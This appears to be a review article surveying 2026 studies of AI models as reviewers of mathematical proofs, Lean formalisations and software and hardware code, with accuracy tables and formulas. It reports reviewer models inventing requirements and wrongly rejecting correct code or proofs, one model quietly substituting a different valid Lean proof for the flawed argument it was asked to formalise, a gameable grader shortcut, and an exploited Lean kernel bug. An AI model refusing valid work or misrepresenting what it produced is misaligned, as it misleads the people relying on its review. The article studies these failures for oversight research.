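Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap reviewer to filter out incorrect proofs before comparing the style of the correct ones in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They estimated that GPT-5.4 would cost about $4,800 for the main benchmark and over $12,000 with their additional experiments. They tried GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, and OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained to judge proofs, but each was either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favour of proofs written by certain models.

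This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of the voting system, which Petrov and colleagues did not test. A vote could raise a reviewer's overall accuracy without removing such a bias. Naik and colleagues did not break down their results by the model that wrote each proof, so their study can't show whether this happened.

Petrov and colleagues solved their problem by switching to questions with known final answers. GPT-OSS-120B compared each solution's answer with the known one and then checked whether the argument was complete. On a sample of 200 solutions, this filter gave the right verdict 93.5% of the time. Its true accuracy is probably slightly lower, because the researchers checked by hand only the cases where the filter and GPT-5.4 disagreed. In ten of its 13 known mistakes, the filter accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of these solutions could plausibly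 have been completed, which is consistent with the tendency of reviewer models to fill gaps for the author.

A frontier reviewer can also accept bad proofs, even when a weaker model wrote them. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for two of the hardest problems at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison did not fix this, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgments.

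GPT-5 had a detection rate of 85%, but every proof it accepted was wrong. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever correct proofs are rare. Suppose one proof in 20 is correct, and a reviewer misses 14% of the flawed proofs and rejects 14% of the correct ones, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the vote. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept 43 of the 50 correct ones and 133 of the 950 flawed ones, so only 24% of the accepted proofs would be correct. People most want help with checking on hard problems, which are also where an author model is most likely to produce many failed attempts.

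A grader can also score well by using features unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of marked proofs. The rule rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof that contains a line of dashes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

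Naik and colleagues did not use that collection, but most of the correct proofs in ProofArena, one of the three they did use, came from Gemini. A reviewer could do well on ProofArena merely by recognising Gemini's style. The team's voting system improved results on all three collections, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Reviewers trained on mathematics

If general-purpose reviewers miss errors, one remedy is to train a specialist reviewer. The Hard2Verify results can be used to compare the two. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. A step passed only if it was correct, was properly justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake.

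The mathematics-trained reviewers in this test were process reward models, which give each step of a solution a score. The best known, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had scored 78.3 on an older test, ProcessBench, for finding the first error in a solution. On Hard2Verify, it scored 37.3. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flawed solutions in which the reviewer names the right step and the share of correct solutions it accepts:

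score = 2 × (errors located) × (correct solutions accepted) / (errors located + correct solutions accepted)

A reviewer that accepts everything gets zero, because it locates no errors.

| Reviewer | Training | Steps judged, balanced accuracy | Whole solutions judged, balanced accuracy | First error located, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Mathematics | 55.8 | 66.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 56.0 | 61.1 | 16.4 |
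| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 57.6 | 63.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 48.8 | 55.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 75.2 | 83.9 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 78.1 | 83.9 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | General | 86.5 | 89.7 | 69.7 |

Both mathematically trained models scored more than twice as high at locating the first error as general models of the same family and size, though the larger one was no better than its general counterpart at judging individual steps. But GPT-OSS-20B, a newer general model less than a third the size of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, beat it on all three measures. General reasoning ability was a better basis for choosing a reviewer here than specialist training, much as in the medical tests.

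A drop like the one from 78.3 to 37.3 can also happen to a general model. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted nearly everything. The new test has harder problems and stronger authors, whose errors are generally harder to detect. Process reward models have an additional handicap because they are typically trained to judge whether a step could lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is justified, and most problems in Hard2Verify have no short final answer.

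OPC-R1-8B shows a similar decline. On the Open Proof Corpus, which also supplied its training data, it was right 83.8% of the time, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4%. It was right only 71.5% of the time on the solutions from Petrov and colleagues, who suspect that the problems were harder and that the stronger solvers' mistakes were more convincing. Their own filter scored 93.5%, but the comparison isn't fair because the filter used a much larger model and knew the final answers.

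Mahdavi and colleagues looked more closely at what a reviewer learns from such training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on expert-marked proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, using reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. On a different collection of contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of all correct proofs.

They then tested it on solutions, half right and half wrong, to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with right answers rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. It also became much stricter, accepting only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. These figures imply that its detection rate rose from about 56% to 90%, but its balanced accuracy fell from about 62% to 53%.

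Some of those extra rejections may be justified, since a solution can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. But if the training had made the model better at following the mathematics, right answers should have become noticeably more common among the solutions it accepted. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model mostly learned to notice signs of a poorly written proof, such as missing justifications. That skill is useful for grading contest entries, but it would be little help against a strong author that writes polished proofs containing an error.

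### Deciding how many points a proof deserves

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, gave models the harder job of awarding marks from 0 to 7. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts then marked each of the 48 resulting solutions.

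The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ *wO* / Σ *wE*

Here, *O* is how often each pair of marks occurs, *E* is how often it would occur by chance, and *w* is the squared difference between the two marks, divided by 49. A disagreement of two points therefore counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives about 0. The two experts reached 0.76, though they gave the same mark only 58% of the time.

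None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached an agreement score of 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even with a reference answer and the marking scheme. Without this material, the best model scored 0.53. Adding it raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and a few smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini, did worse with it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference answer and invented claims.

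These results look much worse than Naik and colleagues' balanced accuracies of 77% to 88%, but the tasks are different. A reviewer can correctly reject a proof without knowing whether it deserves two points or five. The planted errors were also meant to be subtle. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

To see whether training would help, Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write many more flawed proofs with known marks. They then fine-tuned two general models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on these proofs. The table shows each model's agreement and the average number of points by which its marks were too high (negative if too low).

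| Model and training | Agreement with reference | Points too high with reference | Agreement without reference | Points too high without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 0.02 | 3.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before | 0.36 | 1.54 | −0.11 | −3.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Both models improved with a reference answer. Without one, training brought the average mark close to the right level, but agreement stayed near chance because the models had not learned which proofs deserved more points. The reviewer that Mahdavi and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern.

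Even the improvement with a reference may be partly due to familiarity, because the training proofs included solutions to the same USAMO problems. But both models answered without their usual reasoning phase, so they may be able to mark better than the table shows.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. The model writes a defence of each possible mark, from 0 to 7, and then acts as a judge and rates how fair each mark is. After rating every mark once, it repeatedly returns to the mark with the highest value of

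average rating + *c* √(2 ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the current round, *N* is the number of times it has already rated that mark, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term favours marks it has rated less often, so an early misjudgment doesn't decide the result.

This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts using the best of three prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement stayed at 0.66. The method works only with a reference answer and a marking scheme, which competition organisers write in advance but a new theorem doesn't have.

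## Checking research mathematics written by AI

Sometimes only a few people know an area of mathematics well enough to check a new theorem in it, and models can now write proofs much faster than those people can read them. A reviewer model that can't certify that a proof is correct may still be useful if it filters out most wrong proofs before an expert sees them and rarely rejects a valid one.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a measurable aim for the reviewer: catch as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate, the share of valid proofs it rejects, below a fixed limit such as 5%. They limit false alarms because valid proofs of hard problems are rare, and nobody will look again at one the reviewer has rejected. If the reviewer accepts a wrong proof, an expert can still catch it but has to spend time reading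 it.

### How many proofs an expert has to read

Let *p* be the share of proofs that are valid, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. For each valid proof that gets through, an expert who reads everything the reviewer accepts will on average read

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *f*)]

proofs. The 1 is the valid proof itself, and the rest is the number of wrong proofs accepted alongside it. Suppose that 5% of the proofs are valid and the reviewer loses 5% of those. The formula then becomes 1 + 20(1 − *d*). A detection rate of 36% means 13.8 readings per valid proof, and a rate of 58% means 9.4. With no reviewer, the expert would read 20. If half the proofs were valid, the same improvement in detection would only reduce the readings from 1.67 to 1.44, so a better filter matters most when nearly everything is wrong.

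The formula counts every reading equally, however long it takes, but an expert may dismiss one wrong proof in minutes and need a week for another. The wrong proofs that get past a reviewer are probably the slower ones to dismiss, so the percentage of expert hours saved could be smaller than the percentage of readings saved.

### Proposing errors and judging them

The method, OSVerify, uses separate model calls to look for errors and to judge them:

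1. A model cuts the proof into two consecutive parts and then cuts each part again, stopping early if a part is too simple to split. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its halves and its quarters.
2. For each piece, a model reads the problem, the full proof and the piece, and lists possible errors. It has to quote the faulty passage and explain how the error would ruin the proof. When it examines the whole proof, it also looks for strategic failures, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence.
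3. A new call gets the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and labels the error not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any single error received. The system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

The proposer is instructed to flag any important step that seems to lack justification, whereas the judge is instructed to treat rejecting a valid proof as worse than missing an error. The judge should also check that any counterexample meets all the conditions of the claim it is meant to disprove. It can also be hard to decide whether a real error is serious. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that models tend to confuse important errors in mathematics papers with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

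Judging a named error should be easier than finding one because the judge knows where to look. For example, one solution in the Hard2Verify collection concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. Once someone singles out that claim, a sketch is enough to refute it. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle, and no three rectangles share a corner. Yet the collection's expert annotators had passed the solution. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions and changed the labels of five of the 42 that the annotators had passed. An independent expert confirmed the changes.

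On research-level proofs, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher at judging proposed errors than at judging whole proofs. When it judged whole proofs, it gave a randomly chosen wrong proof a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it scored a serious one above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because humans labeled which proofs were wrong, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, decided which proposed errors were serious. Some imaginary errors may also be very easy to dismiss.

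Asking the reviewer to reread the whole proof doesn't have the same effect. GPT-OSS-120B's detection rate on the research-level proofs stayed at 35.6% when the number of votes per proof rose from 16 to 64. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't direct its attention to the faulty step.

### Results with deliberately weak reviewers

Nie and colleagues chose two fairly weak general-purpose reviewers, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Mini, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably. The reviewers had no reference answers. The research-level set contains 94 solutions to the 20 problems of First Proof, a project to which mathematicians contribute questions from their own work. Of the solutions, 59 are wrong and 35 valid. Humans wrote 17 of them, and most of the rest came from AI systems, including GPT and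 Gemini models.

The table shows detection rates in per cent when the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The Putnam is a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.

| Reviewer and method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify with trained judge | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
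| GPT-5 Mini, 16 votes | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

A zero means that the reviewer rejected too many valid proofs in its own verdicts, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. On the research-level proofs, OSVerify raised GPT-OSS-120B's detection rate from 35.9% with voting to 58.0%. OSVerify also did better than voting when both processed about the same amount of text, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

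The trained judge learned from 1,687 proposed errors and was rewarded for correctly deciding whether each one justified rejecting the proof. None came from First Proof, so the further rise to 62.3% suggests that the skill carries over to new problems. The larger gain on the Putnam set is harder to interpret because most of the training examples came from Putnam problems. In addition, all the valid proofs in that set are official solutions and all the wrong ones came from models, so a reviewer could do well by recognising how official solutions are written.

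These detection rates are all somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on. With 35 valid research-level proofs, a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one wrong rejection, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two proofs. Wrongly rejecting one proof in 35 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 15%. The comparison with voting is less affected, because they chose the voting thresholds the same way.

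For the Putnam set, they also used 100 other valid solutions to set the threshold in advance, aiming to be 90% confident of rejecting no more than 5% of valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs (78%) and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because some of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16, which left no higher threshold to choose. They did not run this test on research-level proofs. The same assurance requires at least 45 proofs known to be valid, which may be hard to find in a new area of research.

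Even the trained judge missed more than a third of the wrong research-level proofs. Raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10% increased its detection rate only from 62.3% to 62.7%. This suggests that in most of the missed proofs, the proposer never named the real error, or the judge almost always dismissed it. If the main cause is that the proposer never named the error, a reviewer's lack of knowledge mostly limits its search for errors, and better judging can't fix that.

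The standard for research-level proofs was also lenient. Reviewers were told to accept expert-level sketches and to treat a gap as minor, even if filling it would take a difficult lemma, unless they could show that the approach failed. Mathematicians often write this way for one another. But if a strong author model makes a mistake, it may well be in a step the model calls routine, and a reviewer that doesn't know the area will find it hard to show that the step fails.

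These experiments probably involve an ability gap, since some of the systems that wrote the proofs are much stronger than the reviewers. The size of the gap is unclear because Nie and colleagues did not measure how many of the problems the reviewers could solve, or report detection rates separately for each system that wrote proofs. Neither reviewer checked proofs from a model specialised in one branch of mathematics.

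### Errors in eleven preprints

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors within 24 hours. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release and that OpenAI revised another 14 within days.

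Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. The preprints' topics included the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the quantum geometric Langlands programme. For this test, the researchers replaced the weak reviewers with a frontier model, which Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, identifies as GPT-6 Astra. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions remained valid after revision.

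The result of 11 out of 11 is not a detection rate, because measuring one would require knowing all the errors in the preprints, including those that OSVerify missed. Nie and colleagues also don't report the number of false alarms. Since every paper contained a real mistake, the test can't show how often the method would approve a paper that has none. However, the errors are more realistic than planted ones, and at least one earlier review had missed them.

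The author was an unreleased model and the reviewer was a public one from the same company. The unreleased model was probably stronger, which would make this another ability gap, but a small one compared with the gap between a frontier model and GPT-OSS-120B. Another of Liu's cases has a clearer gap, though it concerns only one paper. He and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. How OSVerify organised the search seems to have mattered more here than the model's strength, but its developers chose which cases to report.

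Ordinary prompting has also become more useful for checking published mathematics. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were right. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of research. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a section with a calculation he had long doubted. This was not a controlled test, and nobody knows how many errors remain in the other papers, but there were few enough flags for a mathematician to check every one.

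### Rewriting a proof in self-contained modules

A reviewer can also misread a long proof because a condition the proof needs is many pages away. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* by having a model rewrite the proof before it is reviewed. The rewritten version consists of modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. It also records which modules rely on which others, and it can't contain circular dependencies. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A final model call sorts the objections by seriousness and gives a verdict.

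One flawed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem showed that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero members of *S* had the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second. In the rewritten proof, the earlier result appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the reviewer noticed the mismatch.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on 16 First Proof submissions in which human referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, it found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proofs. About 77% of its objections matched errors the referees had identified, compared with 76% for ordinary reading. The difference in detection is about three errors, so this is weak evidence by itself. They also tested the method on 100 research papers whose authors had later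 corrected a particular lemma or theorem. It again found more of the known errors than ordinary reading and raised fewer other objections, but even eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

This improvement seems to come from stating each module's premises explicitly, not just from cutting the proof into pieces. Mahdavi and colleagues found that judging a proof step by step did not help, and Barkallah and colleagues got worse results when they graded the original steps one at a time, with or without the full solution.

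Rewriting reduces how much the reviewer has to remember and interpret, but the reviewer still has to determine whether the premises imply the conclusion. A model that lacks the field knowledge to judge a cited theorem will have the same difficulty when that theorem appears in a tidy module. The model doing the rewriting may also repair a mistake or add one. Barkallah and colleagues can reduce this risk by running extra comparisons with the original.

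Pseudo-formalization also works well as the source of proposed errors for OSVerify. Nie and colleagues tested this combination with GPT-OSS-120B on Hard2Verify. At a 5% false-alarm limit, adding OSVerify's judge to pseudo-formalization raised the detection rate from 89.6% to 94.4%. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate rose from zero to 92.6%.

### Proofs that a program can check

With Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a reviewer doesn't need to follow the argument. The author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic, so the check works however much more the author knows than the reviewer.

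The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme case of mathematics written with AI that no expert could have checked by reading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude in November 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Members of the Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

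Writing proofs in Lean used to be too slow for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page OpenAI paper on the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Many AI agents worked at the same time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but formalisation is clearly much faster than it was.

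The reviewer's main remaining task is to decide whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so reviewers could compare Alpöge's code with a standard version. New results often need new definitions, which leave more room for dispute. Liu notes that critics questioned whether the formal statement in OpenAI's fluid-flow proof matched the informal one.

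A mismatch between a mathematical claim and its Lean translation can be easy to miss because the code still runs. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes such mismatches as the most common failure of automatic translation. The translating model may drop a condition, prove a weaker result, or choose definitions that make the claim empty. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every prime divisible by 4 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes.

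Experts make mistakes of this kind too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people formalised and reviewed the statements, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited them and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. The researchers checked these findings by hand. Nobody has since found another mistake in the formal statements.

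This is encouraging for generalist reviewers. Comparing two versions of a statement still takes mathematical knowledge, but it is much less work than checking a proof, and the reviewer can see both versions. *AIProver* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic by having a model match each clause of the theorem to a part of the code, then look for anything in the code that the theorem doesn't require.

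A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used different reasoning, so someone who saw only that the code had passed might wrongly conclude that the written argument was sound. Readers who want to understand or build on a result therefore still need someone to review the text. OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten results it announced in August 2026, but *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that one specialist reviewer still called for a major revision of compressed passages in one chapter.

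Finally, the kernel itself can have bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* discusses a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited such a bug. Everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, found the trick. The post's author is betting that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers.

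## Reviewing code for bugs

Most software comes with a plain-language description and some tests, but no formal specification that a program like Lean's kernel could check it against. So a reviewer has to judge whether the code matches the description. Researchers have disagreed about how often models wrongly reject correct code, partly because some of the programs that researchers labelled correct had bugs.

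### The dispute over false alarms

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five general-purpose models short Python programs from three public collections. Each task had a description, a correct program and a buggy one. There was no author model, so the experiment tests how well reviewers apply their knowledge of programming, not how they cope with an expertise gap. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 61% when they also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. The largest increase was GPT-4o's, from 36% to 88% on Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), one of the three collections. Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct programs made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement.

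In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and added some Java programs. One buggy program was meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual method replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, and stops when the second number is zero. Starting from (35, 21), it goes through (21, 14) and (14, 7) to (7, 0), so the answer is 7. The buggy program put the remainder first and kept *b* second. It went from (35, 21) to (14, 21) and then repeated (14, 21) forever, because 14 divided by 21 leaves 14. Claude Haiku traced these calls, pointed out the repetition and moved the remainder to second place. The repaired program returned 7 and passed its tests.

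Farrag found far fewer false alarms than Jin and Chen had. The table shows the false-alarm rates in per cent.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, labels also checked against the descriptions | 3.7 | 5.9 |

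The biggest drop, from 41.9% to 14.9%, came with the newer models, though some settings changed too. Much of the rest came from correcting the labels. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The collection's 533 pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so a single mislabelled program could count as several false alarms. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The supposedly correct program returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which 7 does not divide, so a reviewer that rejected the program was right.

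With the corrected labels, the reviewers caught 99.0% of buggy programs when asked for a verdict alone. But Jin and Chen were right about the effect of the prompt. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false-alarm rate in every row of the table, by roughly 35% to 60% of its starting value.

The label checks also provide a small test on unplanted errors. Of the 424 programs that had passed the stronger tests, 79 failed on some valid input. The published rates imply that reviewers rejected these 79 roughly 40% of the time when they gave only a verdict and 60% of the time when they also explained and fixed the code. These rates are probably too high, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Many of the defects are obscure, such as a Java calculation that goes wrong when a number gets too large, and some teams would not care about them. Still,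 the gap between 40% and 99% suggests that the planted bugs were unusually easy to catch. The results also suggest that some of the extra strictness of the explain-and-fix prompt was useful.

The longer explain-and-fix prompt is more useful to a developer, who can check the proposed fixes, than to an automatic filter that uses only the verdict. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, either prompt catches about 9.9 of them. The explain-and-fix prompt adds two false alarms but supplies 9.2 fixes that pass the tests, so the filter gets the extra false alarms and little else. Accepting the fixes unread would be risky, because 17.5% of the fixes to programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

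These are short, self-contained functions, and the collections have been public for years, so the reviewers may have seen the solutions in training. The 99.0% is weak evidence of how well they would review a change to a large program.

### Hardware code

Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, is more specialised. Much of a Verilog program runs in parallel, timed by a clock, so habits from ordinary programming can mislead a reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 general-purpose models on 114 pairs of short circuit descriptions, one correct and one buggy. Most of the bugs were natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are older than most of the reviewers and probably weaker. The test therefore shows whether generalists know enough about a specialised field, but not whether they can review a stronger model's code.

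Llama 3.3 70B missed 26% of the buggy modules, while every other reviewer missed at most 3.5%. The reviewers differed far more in how many correct modules they rejected, from 2% to 59%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 both caught 96.5% of the bugs, but Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct modules and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. If one module in ten were buggy, about 86% of the modules Haiku rejected would be buggy, compared with 27% of those GPT-5.4 rejected.

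Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of the field. They misapplied Verilog's rules about the width of numbers, or rejected legal features of SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. In other cases, reviewers invented requirements about timing or how a circuit should reset. The best reviewers made few such mistakes, so a generalist can evidently know enough Verilog to review modules of this size.

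The weaker reviewers did better when asked to reason step by step before giving a verdict. By default, they had to state the verdict before the reason. Gemma 4 once accepted a module and then explained that the module was buggy and computed the wrong logical operation. Asking for reasoning first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help. This may explain why Jin and Chen's longer prompt did not make reviewers more accurate, since it also asked for the verdict first and for an explanation only if the verdict was "no".

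Mahmud also compared natural and planted bugs in the same 42 circuits. The 12 reviewers missed a natural bug in 28 of 504 judgments and a planted one in 9 of 504. Both rates are low, but the reviewers were about three times as likely to miss a natural bug.

The models sometimes rejected buggy code for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they cited a legal language feature as the error and did not mention the reset.

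### When the author is the better programmer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempt 116 recent programming-contest problems, then review both sets of programs. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the original program or an improved one. Claude was clearly better at this task, solving 91.4% of the problems alone compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5, so the study tested a stronger model reviewing a weaker one and the reverse. The repair and breakage counts below follow from the published comparisons.

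| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken | Share right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |

Review by GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, made Claude's work worse, breaking more than four programs for every one it repaired. GPT-5.5 was able to find bugs, since it repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failed programs. Claude's ten failures seem to have been harder, because Claude could repair only three of them itself. Claude had so few wrong programs that even a modest rate of unnecessary changes to the correct ones outweighs the repairs.

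The repair counts may understate how many bugs reviewers noticed, because a reviewer can notice a bug and fail to fix it. The instructions also invited reviewers to improve inefficient code, which gave them a reason to rewrite programs that already worked. A reviewer that could only accept or reject programs would not have broken any of them. Using Claude alone cost about half as much as having it review GPT-5.5's code and solved slightly more problems.

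*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses natural errors and code from real projects. GPT-5.4, working as an agent that can explore and edit a project's files, tried to resolve 154 issues that users had reported in ten open-source Python projects. Of its patches, 101 failed the projects' own hidden tests, mostly because they left out something the issue required.

To fix one issue, GPT-5.4 had to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. It found the right place, added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), and wrote a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still passes the check. The patch looks complete, and a reviewer has to remember this quirk of Python to see the omission.

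Six reviewers from older or smaller model tiers judged the patches. Guo and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewers could resolve the issues themselves, so the size of the gap is unknown. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates in per cent for 122 of the patches. For the middle column, the reviewers saw an organised summary of the requirements, the changes and possible omissions. For the last column, they also learned whether the patch had passed the official tests.

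| Reviewer | Summary only | With official test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 75 | 98 / 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69 / 66 | 96 / 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43 / 44 | 91 / 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 / 41 | 100 / 0 |
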